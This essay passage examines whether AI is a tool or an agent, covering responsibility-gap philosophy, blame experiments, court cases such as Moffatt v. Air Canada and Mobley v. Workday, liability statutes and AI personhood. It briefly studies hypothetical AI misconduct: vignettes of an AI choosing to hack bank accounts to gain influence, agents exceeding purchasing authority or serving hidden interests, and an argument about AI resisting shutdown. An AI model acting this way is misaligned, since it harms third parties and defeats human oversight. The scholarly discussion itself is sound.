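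No sentence in the collection assigned responsibility to AI. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because using the same rule, Poudyal found only four phrases that assigned responsibility to anyone, three to students and one to institutions. A separate count identified 166 duties, 33 of them with no stated holder.

### The 2012 prediction

Karnofsky expected advanced AI to work as a tool by default. Whether he was right depends partly on whether one counts people or work. Johnston and colleagues compared Codex with ChatGPT over 28 days, mostly in May and June 2026:

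| Group | Share of users who used Codex | Codex's share of the text produced |
|---|---|---|
| Individual users | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| Users in organisations | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI employees | Almost all | 99.8% |

More people still used the chatbot, ChatGPT, than the agent, Codex. But Codex accounted for more text in organisations, and its weekly users had increased more than fivefold since January. The comparison is rough because the products overlap. ChatGPT used an external tool in 21.9% of its turns, and Codex used none in about 40% of its turns. The figures also leave out other companies' agents.

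Karnofsky's prediction described the first popular chatbots well but has become steadily less accurate since. Gwern's reply, that competition would push people out of the process, explains the change better. Anthropic introduced automatic approval because users who had to approve every step couldn't start a large job and leave it running. The change has gone furthest in programming, where people can check much of the result by running it. An email to a professor is harder to test before sending, and the students wanted to read theirs first.

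## Responsibility: the theory and the experiments on blame

Step 5 of the argument is that people should control a tool and that a tool bears no responsibility for what it does. The second claim sounds harmless as long as a person bears the responsibility instead. But a user who lets a coding agent run for hours without approving its commands may not know what it will do next, and the company that built it may not know either. If the agent then deletes a customer's records, it isn't obvious that anyone deserves the blame.

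### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias starts from the principle that we can fairly hold people responsible only for what they control. They must know the relevant facts and be free to choose between alternatives.

With ordinary machines, this principle divides responsibility between the maker and the user. The maker specifies how the machine behaves in normal use, and a user who follows the instructions accepts responsibility for the results. If you burn down your house with a candle, you are at fault, unless the candle exploded, in which case the manufacturer is at fault because nobody expects a candle to explode.

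Matthias argues that this arrangement breaks down when machines learn. He imagines an office lift that keeps adapting to passenger traffic by trial and error. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. The delay wasn't an ordinary defect either, since anything that learns by trial and error has to make some mistakes.

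In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) asks who is responsible when an autonomous weapon does something we would normally call a war crime. He considers the designers or programmers, the officer who ordered its use, and the machine itself, and rejects all three. In a passage that Danaher (2017) quotes in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, he says the more autonomous a weapon is, the less we can properly blame its designers or the officer. He argues that we can't hold the machine responsible either, because we can't punish it.

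Together, their arguments run roughly as follows:

1. We can fairly blame people for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it, including some ability to foresee it.
2. Some machines act in ways that no designer, owner or user can sufficiently control or foresee.
3. We cannot fairly blame the machine.
4. So there are harms for which we cannot fairly blame anyone.

Matthias and Sparrow draw different lessons from this conclusion. Matthias thinks people can't do without learning machines, because fixed programs are too simple for tasks like exploring planets or controlling traffic, so morality and law will have to adapt. Sparrow holds that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it, and concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

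### Escaping control without deserving blame

The argument requires that a machine escape human control, but not that the machine be blameworthy. If the lift deserved blame for stranding the executive, there would be no gap in responsibility. Matthias sets aside whether machines are really intelligent, because the gap "concerns the human part of the human–machine relationship".

Someone who thinks AI is only a tool can therefore accept all four steps. A tool can be out of control, like the car whose brakes have failed. Calling a machine a tool rules out blaming it, but doesn't identify a person to blame.

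In *The Start Button Problem*, Calderonio (2025) tries to get from the one to the other. He argues that machines don't really act, because they do nothing until someone starts them and they can't refuse to start. He imagines an automated factory where a person presses a button and robots build the cars. When the robots find that a part is missing, they improvise a substitute. Calderonio holds that they haven't decided anything, but he concedes that it may be too much to hold the person who pressed the button entirely responsible for the altered car, since that person could neither foresee nor control the change. So even if the robots' movements aren't actions, the second premise can still be true of them.

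### Carelessness, accidents and acceptable risk

Many philosophers doubt that the gap exists or matters. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, describes an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to identify or reduce the risks. She can't predict what it will do, and it injures some bystanders. She is clearly to blame, because she should have taken more care with a vehicle she couldn't predict.

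A gap can therefore arise only when nobody was careless or meant any harm. Königs asks what is special about those cases. If you maintain an ordinary car properly and its brakes fail anyway, you aren't to blame for the crash, and nobody calls that a responsibility gap. People who believe in the gap have to find something a person could do blamelessly with an autonomous machine but not with an ordinary one.

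Matthias's candidate is selling a machine that is certain to make mistakes. He says an error in an ordinary program is always the programmer's, whereas a learning lift can't improve without errors. But the manufacturer still chooses whether to sell the lift and what to tell the buyer. Matthias allows in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for failing to warn buyers of the dangers. If the warnings are clear and the risks are reasonable, the executive's long wait looks much like an ordinary accident.

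Königs doesn't deny that gaps could exist, but he thinks they would be less worrying than people suppose. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that a gap that troubles nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. This dispute is largely about the word "gap", since Königs says that if gaps are problematic by definition, he would deny that there are any. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, also by Danaher, argues that some gaps are even welcome.

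Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He thinks our ways of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to cope with new machines. They may well be, but a practice can change without becoming fair. If an army adopted a rule of always blaming the commanding officer, Sparrow would still object that the officer had no control over the weapon.

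In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) argue that when a machine does harm, either nobody deserves blame or someone deserves it indirectly. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but is to blame for getting into the car. Similarly, engineers may be to blame for a self-driving car's crash if their negligence months earlier caused it. Indirect blame also answers the worry that people will use autonomous machines to escape blame, since anyone who sets up a machine for that purpose is to blame for doing so.

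In a later paper, *Artificial agents* (2024), Veluwenkamp and Hindriks go further and argue that the idea of a responsibility gap contradicts itself. They define a gap as a case in which a machine does something for which blame is fitting, but we can't blame any human. They reason that if blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and there can't be a reason to do something impossible. So whenever blame is fitting, it must be possible to blame someone.

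This counts against their definition, but the four-step argument doesn't include the claim that blame is fitting. Its conclusion is only that we can't fairly blame anyone. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would call such a case an accident, and it is still disputed whether anything morally wrong remains after an accident of this kind.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think philosophers see a wrong here because they compare machines with adults. Sparrow, for example, writes that a human who did what the weapon did would face a charge of war crimes. They reply that a machine that can't respond to moral reasons is more like a young child. If a toddler causes an accident and the parents weren't careless, we don't look for someone else to blame.

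In their view, the real danger is a "control gap", in which a machine has less control over its behaviour than it morally ought to have. A self-driving car doesn't need to understand why running people over is wrong, but it has to drive as if it did. It needs enough control to keep the risk at a level that others can reasonably accept. We may forgive a sober driver who was dazzled by the sun, because human eyes have limits, and still demand better of a machine that doesn't have to rely on eyes. The people who design, make and regulate the machine have the duty to close the gap.

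This question is more useful to an engineer because it arises before anyone gets hurt. It also applies equally to tools and agents. But someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and a victim may want more than an assurance that the risk was within the limit.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that the person who deploys an AI agent has to answer for what it does, even if she isn't at fault. Their example is a research leader whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. She can't read them all first without losing the benefit of having the agent, but she can decide in advance what it must never reveal and when it must stop and ask. If it leaks a colleague's unpublished results anyway, then on their account she owes the colleague an explanation, including what precautions she took, because she had the chance to take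 them. This gives the colleague someone to turn to, but it doesn't refute Matthias, since the research leader may not deserve blame.

### When people blame something they call a tool

These philosophers disagree about who should bear responsibility. Psychologists have studied whom people actually hold responsible, usually by asking them to read a short story and rate how responsible each character is.

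Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, gave 746 people stories about a driver with an AI assistant that spoke or made the steering wheel vibrate. The assistant was either active or inactive, and the car either crashed or avoided a crash. Participants rated their agreement that the driver was responsible, and separately that the assistant was, on a scale from −100 (completely disagree) to 100 (completely agree). In a second experiment, 194 people read about a crash involving a warning system without AI.

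The table gives the difference that it made to the average ratings when the system was active instead of inactive:

| Type of system and outcome | Driver | System |
|---|---|---|
| AI, crash | −28 | +47 |
| AI, no crash | −43 | +137 |
| Not AI, crash | −17 | −14 |

People strongly agreed that the AI assistant was a tool, whether or not it was active and whether or not the car crashed. Yet when it was active, they treated it as more responsible and the driver as less responsible. Longin and colleagues had considered that a driver with more information might instead seem more responsible.

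People can call a machine a tool and still give it a share of the responsibility, so the second half of step 5 doesn't describe how they judge machines. They also didn't seem to be using "responsible" only in the loose sense in which worn brakes are responsible for a crash, because then they should have held the system without AI more responsible too.

But the AI's share of the blame was small. The reported differences imply that its average rating after a crash was −14 at most, so people still leaned towards denying that it was responsible. People gave it much more credit when the car avoided a crash, rating it about as responsible as the driver. Longin and colleagues didn't test whether people would also credit a system without AI for preventing a crash.

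The driver's rating also fell, by 17 points, with the non-AI system, although this change wasn't significant in the main analysis. Some of the 28-point fall with the AI assistant may therefore have had a cause other than AI.

The second experiment used much the same stories without the AI label, so it also provides evidence about the name's effect. People held the AI assistant more responsible than the plain warning system. Like the ratings that Langer and colleagues collected, this result counts against the idea that the name suggests an inferior imitation. However, the change of label also indicated a different kind of device, so the name alone may not have caused the difference.

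### One accident in two wordings

In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, Petersen and Almor (2025) tried to vary only the wording of a story about "Dr. A.I.", a language model that recommends a dangerous home cure for a cold. Several people go to hospital and one dies. In the agent version, Dr. A.I. "tried to provide" good advice, used "what it knew" and "made an error". In the instrument version, a company designed it to provide good advice from the company's data, and "a recommendation for a dangerous home cure" was "generated by Dr A.I."

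After excluding those who didn't finish or couldn't recall the story, Petersen and Almor analysed the answers of 122 students at the University of South Carolina. Each student rated the AI, the company and the patients separately for responsibility, on a scale from 1 to 100. The averages were:

| Who or what | Agent version | Instrument version |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| The company | 72.1 | 69.3 |
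| The patients | 42.8 | 42.1 |

The wording barely changed these averages. Petersen and Almor point out that averages are a poor summary because many students chose 0, 50 or 100. They therefore used a statistical model that accounted for each student's reported experience with AI. In that model, students with little experience held the AI more responsible in the agent version, but students with more experience didn't.

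They also report that the agent version reduced the responsibility people assigned to the company. If so, a company could protect itself by describing its product as an agent. But the company's raw average was nearly three points higher in the agent version. Both results can be correct, because in this kind of model the estimated effect of wording may apply to people with a particular level of experience rather than to the average person. The reported reduction therefore doesn't show that a whole audience would assign the company less responsibility.

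The evidence for an effect of wording is weak. The key results only just passed the usual threshold for significance, and half of the students rated their experience of AI at 10 or less out of 100. The two stories also differed in more than grammar. Only the agent version says outright that there was an error, which gives readers a reason to hold the AI responsible whether or not it sounds like an agent.

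The students' ratings of the AI's responsibility varied more clearly with experience than with wording. The quarter with the least experience gave the AI an average of 60, compared with 34 for the quarter with the most. Perhaps people who know these systems better are less inclined to think of them as agents, but experience wasn't randomly assigned, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

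### Who chose the crime

Petersen and Almor changed the words and tried to keep the events the same. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, changed the events. In all five of their experiments, someone loses money because an AI or a person hacks bank accounts. In one experiment, about 160 people from Britain and the United States each read one of three versions:

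- **Low AI agency:** the user tells the AI to make money by hacking bank accounts.
- **Medium AI agency:** the user tells the AI to make money, and it chooses hacking.
- **High AI agency:** the AI works out that money would give it more influence, and chooses hacking to get it.

Participants rated the user and the AI separately, from 0 to 100, on how far each caused the loss and how much each was to blame:

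| AI agency | Cause: user | Cause: AI | Blame: user | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| Medium | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| High | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

Participants' judgments of blame depended on who chose the crime. Once the AI had chosen to hack the accounts, it made no real difference whether it had also chosen the goal or was pursuing someone else's, though that distinction may matter to philosophers.

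Even an AI that was following orders received 47 points of blame, so people didn't treat it as a mere tool. A user who had chosen neither the goal nor the crime still received 49, perhaps because the AI developed its plan after dealing with the user.

In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles. A person who hacked accounts on an AI's orders received about 87 points of blame, compared with 47 for an AI that did so on a person's orders. When the instruction was only to make money, a person who chose to hack received 94 and an AI that chose to hack received 74. Carro and Lagnado attribute these differences to people seeing an AI as less free to refuse. The comparison isn't perfect, because they recruited the participants for the swapped stories separately.

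In a further experiment, the story included the company that had developed the AI. In the medium-agency version, the company had failed to run security tests that could have revealed the problem. People considered the company about as much a cause of the loss as the AI. Compared with people who had read the story without the company, they gave the AI almost the same ratings but the user lower ones, even though the new story added that the user had left the AI unsupervised.

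Carro and Lagnado contrast this with the responsibility gap, since people readily found a human cause for what the AI did. But the company in the story was careless, and Königs argued that carelessness rules out a gap. To find out whether ordinary people accept that nobody is to blame, researchers would need a story in which the company tested the system thoroughly and the user supervised it carefully.

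### Sharing out a fixed total

In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) seem to have found the opposite of what Longin and colleagues found. In four experiments with 1,801 participants in total, a bank employee assessed loans with either an AI system or a human colleague. An audit then found a mistake by the team but did not establish which of them had made it. Participants either imagined being the employee or judged the employee from outside.

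These are the employee's average scores for responsibility, from 0 to 100:

| Experiment | Mistake | Point of view | With an AI | With a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Discrimination | Employee | 48 | 41 |
| 2 | Falsified financial information | Outsider | About 65 | 51 |
| 2 | Wrong file numbers | Outsider | 65 | 54 |
| 3 | Loans too large to repay | Employee | 59 | 48 |
| 4 | Discrimination | Outsider | 64 | 55 |
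| 4 | Discrimination | Employee | 56 | 45 |

In every comparison, participants held the employee with an AI teammate more responsible, even when they were judging themselves. Nyilasy and colleagues conclude that working with AI makes people take on more responsibility.

That doesn't follow from all of their experiments, because in the second and third, participants moved a slider with the employee at one end and the teammate at the other. Every point given to the employee was taken from the teammate.

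Suppose that on separate scales people would give the employee 60 points, a human colleague 60 and an AI 30. The slider records only shares, so the employee would get half of the responsibility with the colleague (60 out of 120) and two thirds with the AI (60 out of 90). The employee's score would rise by about 17 points even though people blamed the employee equally in both teams. People may simply have blamed the AI less than they would have blamed a colleague.

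The first experiment gives better evidence that responsibility really rises, because its slider ran from "I am not responsible" to "I am responsible". However, the instructions still asked people to divide responsibility between themselves and their teammate, and this experiment found the smallest difference, seven points.

Separate ratings don't have to add up to a fixed total. In Petersen and Almor's experiment, the ratings for the AI, the company and the patients added up to about 160 points. When Carro and Lagnado made the AI more independent, participants blamed the AI more and the user less. They chose both changes, whereas with the slider one change would have forced the other.

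Carro and Lagnado's last experiment described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. In the medium-agency version, the parts received 70 and 79 points of blame, each about as much as the whole AI had received in the earlier experiment. The user's blame fell from 50 to 28. Total blame rose, so participants weren't dividing a fixed amount, but they still seem to have blamed the user less because there were more candidates. This comparison is again between separate experiments, and the participants in this one were about eight years older on average.

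When the user had ordered the hacking, describing the AI as two parts didn't reduce the user's blame. Whether blaming a machine protects a person therefore seems to depend partly on whether the machine's behaviour gives that person an excuse. A user who asked only for money has one, because they can say that the AI chose the crime.

This also helps to explain why the bank employee fared worse than the user who asked for money. Participants knew that the AI had made the harmful choice in the hacking story, but in the bank story they knew only that the team had gone wrong. The employee therefore had no such excuse, and participants had to guess who had been free to act differently. In Nyilasy and colleagues' second experiment, they thought the employee had more autonomy than an AI teammate. This accounted for about 5 of the 12 points that having an AI teammate added to the employee's score.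 But participants rated autonomy after responsibility, so some may have called the employee autonomous because they had just held the employee responsible.

How people perceive the AI's mind may also affect whom they blame, though the evidence conflicts. Carro and Lagnado cite a 2024 finding by Joo that people who see more of a mind in an AI blame it more and hold the human less accountable. Nyilasy and colleagues tested whether perceptions of the AI's mind explained their own result and found they did not.

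### Giving blame and deserving it

These ratings don't establish who ought to bear the blame. People gave the hacking AI more than 70 points, but it doesn't follow that the AI deserved any. People can blame things that aren't at fault, as when a driver curses a car for not starting. Sparrow's argument that we can't hold a machine responsible doesn't depend on how many people blame one.

Some of the ratings have a good reason behind them. People blamed the user much more for ordering a crime than for asking for money, in line with Matthias's principle about control. Other ratings are hard to defend. The user who asked for money did the same thing whether the story described one AI or two components, so the change in description can't have halved the blame they deserved. If the effect is real, a company or user accused of causing harm could gain by describing the AI as several components.

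The bank employee is a less clear case. Nyilasy and colleagues stress that participants had no evidence that the employee had made the mistake, so they had no grounds for blaming the employee more than the AI. But the participants' answers make more sense if they meant that the employee should explain what happened and help fix it. Baum and colleagues would ask whether the employee had any say in how the AI worked. If the bank chose the system and set its limits, the bank should give the explanation.

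Deciding that nobody deserves blame also doesn't settle who should pay. In Matthias's example, a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, when the vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody is at fault, and the public bears the cost. The executive in the lift, however, bears the loss himself unless the law or an insurance policy shifts it to someone else.

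## How courts and legislatures classify AI

A court deciding who pays for a harm involving a machine has to fit the machine into a legal class, and there are four main candidates. An instrument is something a person uses, and what it does counts as the user's own act. A product is something a person sells, and its maker may have to pay if a defect causes harm. A legal agent acts for a principal, and its authorised acts bind that principal. A legal person has its own rights and duties, so others can sue it.

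### One order in four classes

Suppose a company tells its AI purchasing agent to buy 10 chairs at $100 each. The program orders 1,000, and the supplier bills the company $100,000.

If the program is an instrument, the company has ordered 1,000 chairs, just as if a clerk had typed two extra zeros. It owes the full $100,000 unless contract law excuses it. American courts may release a buyer from a mistaken order if the seller had reason to know of the mistake, which would help a company that had never bought more than a dozen chairs at a time.

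The same program can be both the company's instrument and the developer's product. Classifying it as a product doesn't change what the company owes the supplier, but it may give the company a claim against the developer for selling defective software. But product liability law mainly covers injuries and damaged property, so a company with 990 unwanted chairs would usually have to rely on its contract with the developer, which may limit how much it can recover.

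If the program were a legal agent, it would have had authority to buy only 10 chairs. The supplier could hold the company to the larger order only by showing apparent authority, meaning that the supplier reasonably believed the program had authority and that the company's conduct led to this belief. *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, by the law professor Deborah DeMott, describes a case decided on this question. A man with an email address at Recovery Express bought scrap railcars, and his cheque for $115,757.36 bounced. The seller sued Recovery Express and lost. The court reasoned that if an email address were enough to show apparent authority, even a night watchman could commit a company to the same contracts as its president.

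By the same reasoning, an order from the company's email address wouldn't be enough to commit it to buying 1,000 chairs. The supplier would have a better case if the company had introduced the program as its regular buyer. In an older case that DeMott describes, Thomas Edison's record company hired singers through an agent and secretly limited the payment terms the agent could offer. The court held the company to the usual terms because the singers had no reason to suspect the limit.

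If a human agent places an order without authority and the supplier can't hold the company to it, the supplier can normally sue the agent for claiming that authority, but would recover nothing by suing a program that has no money.

If the program were a legal person and had bought the chairs in its own name, the supplier could sue the program. But a program with $5,000 in its account could pay only a twentieth of the bill.

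| Class | Who owes the supplier | Who may end up with the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument | The company | The company |
| Product | The company | The developer, if the company can recover from it |
| Legal agent | The company, if it made the program's authority look wide enough | Otherwise the supplier, since the program can't pay |
| Legal person | The program, and perhaps the company as its principal | The supplier, if the program has too little money and the company isn't liable |

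### Why American law treats a program as an instrument

Under section 1.04, comment e, of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a program can be neither a principal nor an agent, which makes it a tool. The *Restatement* is not a statute, but American courts often follow it.

DeMott, who led the drafting, explains that principals and agents must be persons, which includes corporations and governments because they can hold rights and take on obligations. A program can do neither, so the law treats it like a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. If it malfunctions in a way that neither its designer nor its user expected, the user is in the same legal position as someone whose fax machine malfunctioned. DeMott rejects comparing the program to an employee off on a "frolic" of their own, whose employer can sometimes escape liability.

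A program can't be a legal agent, whatever its abilities or goals, because it isn't a person in law. This rules out even a program that negotiates far better than a child, although DeMott points out that a child can be a legal agent and can even bind an adult principal to a contract that the child would be too young to make on their own behalf.

The law can label a program an "agent" and still treat it as a tool. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law for American states, uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that makes deals without human review. The Act's official commentary, as DeMott notes, describes such a program as a machine that is the tool of the person who uses it.

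Some legal scholars want courts to treat sophisticated programs as legal agents, partly to protect users from orders they never authorised. In the case of the chairs, this would move some of the loss from the company to the supplier. That seems undesirable in most cases, because the company chose the program and could have set a spending limit, while the supplier saw only an order. An absurd order is different, but the law on mistakes already covers it.

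Noam Kolt, another law professor, uses agency law to raise questions about AI systems without treating them as legal agents. *Governing AI Agents*, published in the *Notre Dame Law Review* in 2026, combines agency law with economists' work on what goes wrong when one party delegates a job to another. In one example, a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which methods the agent may use, when it should ask for consent, or whether it may hand parts of the job to other agents.

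The purchasing agent raises all of Kolt's main concerns. It may have more information than the company about prices and stock, and it has to infer how far its instructions extend. It might favour a supplier that pays its developer, or pass the job to another program unknown to the company. It could also place hundreds of orders before anyone had checked the first. Principals rely on incentives, monitoring and the threat of legal action to control human agents. Kolt doubts that these will work as well on software that makes decisions people can't interpret, at great speed and scale.

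Riedl and Desai observe that computer scientists and lawyers have both worked out ways to make an agent do what its principal wants and no more. But computer scientists have paid much less attention to loyalty and to third parties, such as a supplier left with a disputed bill.

### The airline's chatbot

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying the ticket. The reply also linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for two flights and applied within the 90 days, but didn't get the reduction.

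British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in 2024. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean in effect that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". The words "separate legal entity" are Rivers's summary of a vaguer argument, though people often attribute them to the airline.

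Rivers held that the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a chatbot or a fixed page. Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. Rivers ordered the airline to pay $812.02, of which $650.88 was for the difference in fares and the rest was for interest and fees.

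Air Canada would probably have lost even if the chatbot had been a legal agent, because companies are normally liable for what their agents tell customers when acting for them. To avoid liability, the airline would have had to show that the chatbot was a legal person speaking only for itself, which is hard to argue about a help service on the airline's own website.

Rivers found negligence, which requires a lack of reasonable care, so an airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have a defence that Air Canada didn't have. The decision is also a small-claims ruling, so it doesn't bind other courts.

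### A software company as the agent

Derek Mobley, an African American man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday for discrimination. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through its hiring software and got none of them. He applied for one at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. Workday replied that it only sold software, and that the laws he relied on apply to employers.

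Those laws define "employer" to include "any agent of" an employer. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), a federal district court in California let the case go ahead on the theory that Workday was its customers' agent. Workday is a company and therefore a legal person, so the ruling fits the *Restatement*.

Judge Rita Lin asked whether employers had handed over one of their traditional functions, such as rejecting applicants. According to Mobley, the software did more than apply criteria "in a rote way", because it recommended some candidates and rejected others. Lin contrasted this with an employer who uses a spreadsheet to sort workers by date of birth and remove everyone over 40. The spreadsheet's maker and the provider of the email service that delivers the rejections aren't the employer's agents, because neither product takes part in deciding whom to hire.

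Lin's distinction resembles the one between tools and agents but differs from it, because hers depends on who chose the screening criteria. In another of her examples, a vendor's program screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, without the employers' knowledge. The employers couldn't be liable for intentional discrimination because they didn't know about the rule, so nobody would be liable unless the vendor counted as their agent. A program with that one fixed rule would have no more of a goal than a thermostat, but the vendor chose its criteria, whereas the employer chose them in the spreadsheet example.

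Lin also refused to treat software differently from people who do the same job. Otherwise, she reasoned, an outside firm that calculated discriminatory pensions by hand would be liable, but it could avoid liability by selling employers a program that did the calculation.

At that stage, Lin had to assume that Mobley's factual claims were true, so her ruling didn't find that Workday had discriminated. She dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination and his theory that Workday was an employment agency.

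In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed other applicants to join the age discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 have since done so. In June, Sellers (2026) reported in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* that the court had again refused to dismiss claims against the company. The claims under California law survived because Workday has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

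The plaintiffs now want to bring class actions on race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two filings from 10 November in which Workday opposed these class actions and asked Lin to break up the age group. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says a court would have to judge job by job whether it was an agent, because each customer chooses which features to switch on and recruiters decide whom to reject.

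Workday also argues that applicants report rejection or silence from the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. This is weak evidence that the features made no difference, since most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing. Comparing rejection rates would be more useful. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

### Laws against blaming the machine

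In California, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The state legislature set this rule in *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which the governor approved on 13 October 2025. The bill added *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which has been in force since 1 January 2026.

*AB 316* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes Rivers at length and adopts the tool view, stating that AI systems "are not responsible actors; they are tools used by human beings". But it also calls the ability to learn and act autonomously AI's hallmark. The two statements are compatible if "tool" describes only the role that people give a machine.

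The law, which doesn't use the word "tool", covers engineered or machine-based systems that vary in their autonomy and have "explicit or implicit objectives", so a court can apply it without deciding whether a system is a tool or an agent. The federal order that renamed AI left the legal definition unchanged, so neither text makes liability depend on what AI is called.

Two trade groups, TechNet and Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill as premature. TechNet also feared that it would make companies liable for any harm associated with AI, even if they had taken every precaution. The committee replied that the bill removed only a theoretical defence that no one seemed to have used in California and that would probably fail anyway.

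The final text addresses much of TechNet's objection by letting defendants present evidence about causation, whether they could have foreseen the harm, and other people's fault. A developer can't argue that the AI caused the harm by itself, but can still argue that no careful developer could have foreseen it. If a court accepts that argument, the victim may go without compensation, so the law only narrows the responsibility gap.

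Connecticut has a similar rule for employment. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that, since 1 October 2026, the state's Senate Bill 5 has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims.

The European Union instead uses product law. Its new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) expressly includes software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A person injured by a defective product doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. In judging whether a product is defective, a court must consider the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after it goes on sale. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the claimant has shown that it is likely.

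The directive would help in cases that negligence law handles badly, such as a thoroughly tested household robot that injures its owner. But it covers only individuals, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to non-business property and loss of non-business data. The company with 1,000 chairs could not use it, and neither could Moffatt, who lost only money. Manufacturers can also escape liability by showing that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

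### Legislatures and AI personhood

No major legal system treats an AI system as a legal person, and some American states have ruled it out in advance. Idaho did so in 2022, in a law that also denies personhood to "environmental elements", animals and inanimate objects. North Dakota followed in 2023 by excluding AI from its legal definition of a person. In 2024 Utah barred government bodies from granting or recognising personhood for AI, land, bodies of water, plants and the weather, among other things.

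These lists suggest that the legislators were at least as worried about lawsuits on behalf of rivers as about machines. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, specifically targets AI and would declare AI systems non-sentient and prevent them from marrying, owning property or managing companies. Although a legislature can decide whether a machine may own property, declaring it non-sentient doesn't affect whether it can feel anything.

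In a resolution of 16 February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider eventually giving the most sophisticated robots a special status as "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Other options in the resolution included compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. The resolution had no legal force, since only the Commission could propose a law. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea in 2018, and the Commission didn't take it up. In October 2020, the Parliament concluded that AI systems didn't need legal personality, because the harm they do nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them.

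### Arguments about personhood

Supporters can point out that a legal person doesn't need a mind. A company can own land and sign contracts, though nobody thinks it has feelings. Lawyers have called companies "artificial persons" for centuries, applying the word "artificial" to things that hold rights and owe debts. In 1819, Chief Justice John Marshall of the US Supreme Court described a corporation as "an artificial being, invisible, intangible". DeMott adds that maritime law sometimes makes a ship itself liable, though people have to choose its lawyer.

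Legal personhood for AI could give victims one clear defendant. If a purchasing program combined a model from one company, software from another and instructions from a third, a supplier might spend years finding out which company caused a mistaken order. Suing the program itself would be easier, provided it had money to pay damages.

The main objection is that an electronic person might have no money. Bryson and two legal scholars, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, warned in 2017 that people could use electronic persons to avoid liability. A company could register its purchasing program as a person, give it $5,000 and leave suppliers to sue it. Something similar happened in 1985, when the International Tin Council, an organisation run by governments but with its own legal personality, ran out of money while owing hundreds of millions of pounds. Its creditors sued the member states, and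 the British courts held that the members didn't have to pay.

A legislature could require every electronic person to carry insurance or hold a minimum sum, but it could impose the same requirement on the company that uses the program. Victims could then claim from both the insurance and the company. Personhood therefore helps victims only if it gives them access to money they couldn't otherwise get.

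It is also unclear who the defendant would be, because a developer can run thousands of copies of a model, update them all overnight and delete the old version. A court that ordered "the program" to pay would first have to decide whether it meant one copy, every copy or the company account they all used.

Other arguments for personhood concern the machine's own interests, and only these depend on what the machine is like inside. If a future system could suffer, the law could let a guardian sue on its behalf, as guardians do for young children. Legislators could also protect such a system without making it a person, much as they ban cruelty to animals without letting animals sue.

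Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein have argued that giving AI systems some rights would make humans safer. An AI system with goals of its own and no rights has little to lose by resisting people who may switch it off. If it could own property and enforce contracts, it could get some of what it wanted by trading with people, and it would lose those gains if it attacked them. Courts could also enforce duties against its property. The argument assumes systems that have lasting goals and care about future trade, so it gives little support for granting rights to a simple purchasing program.

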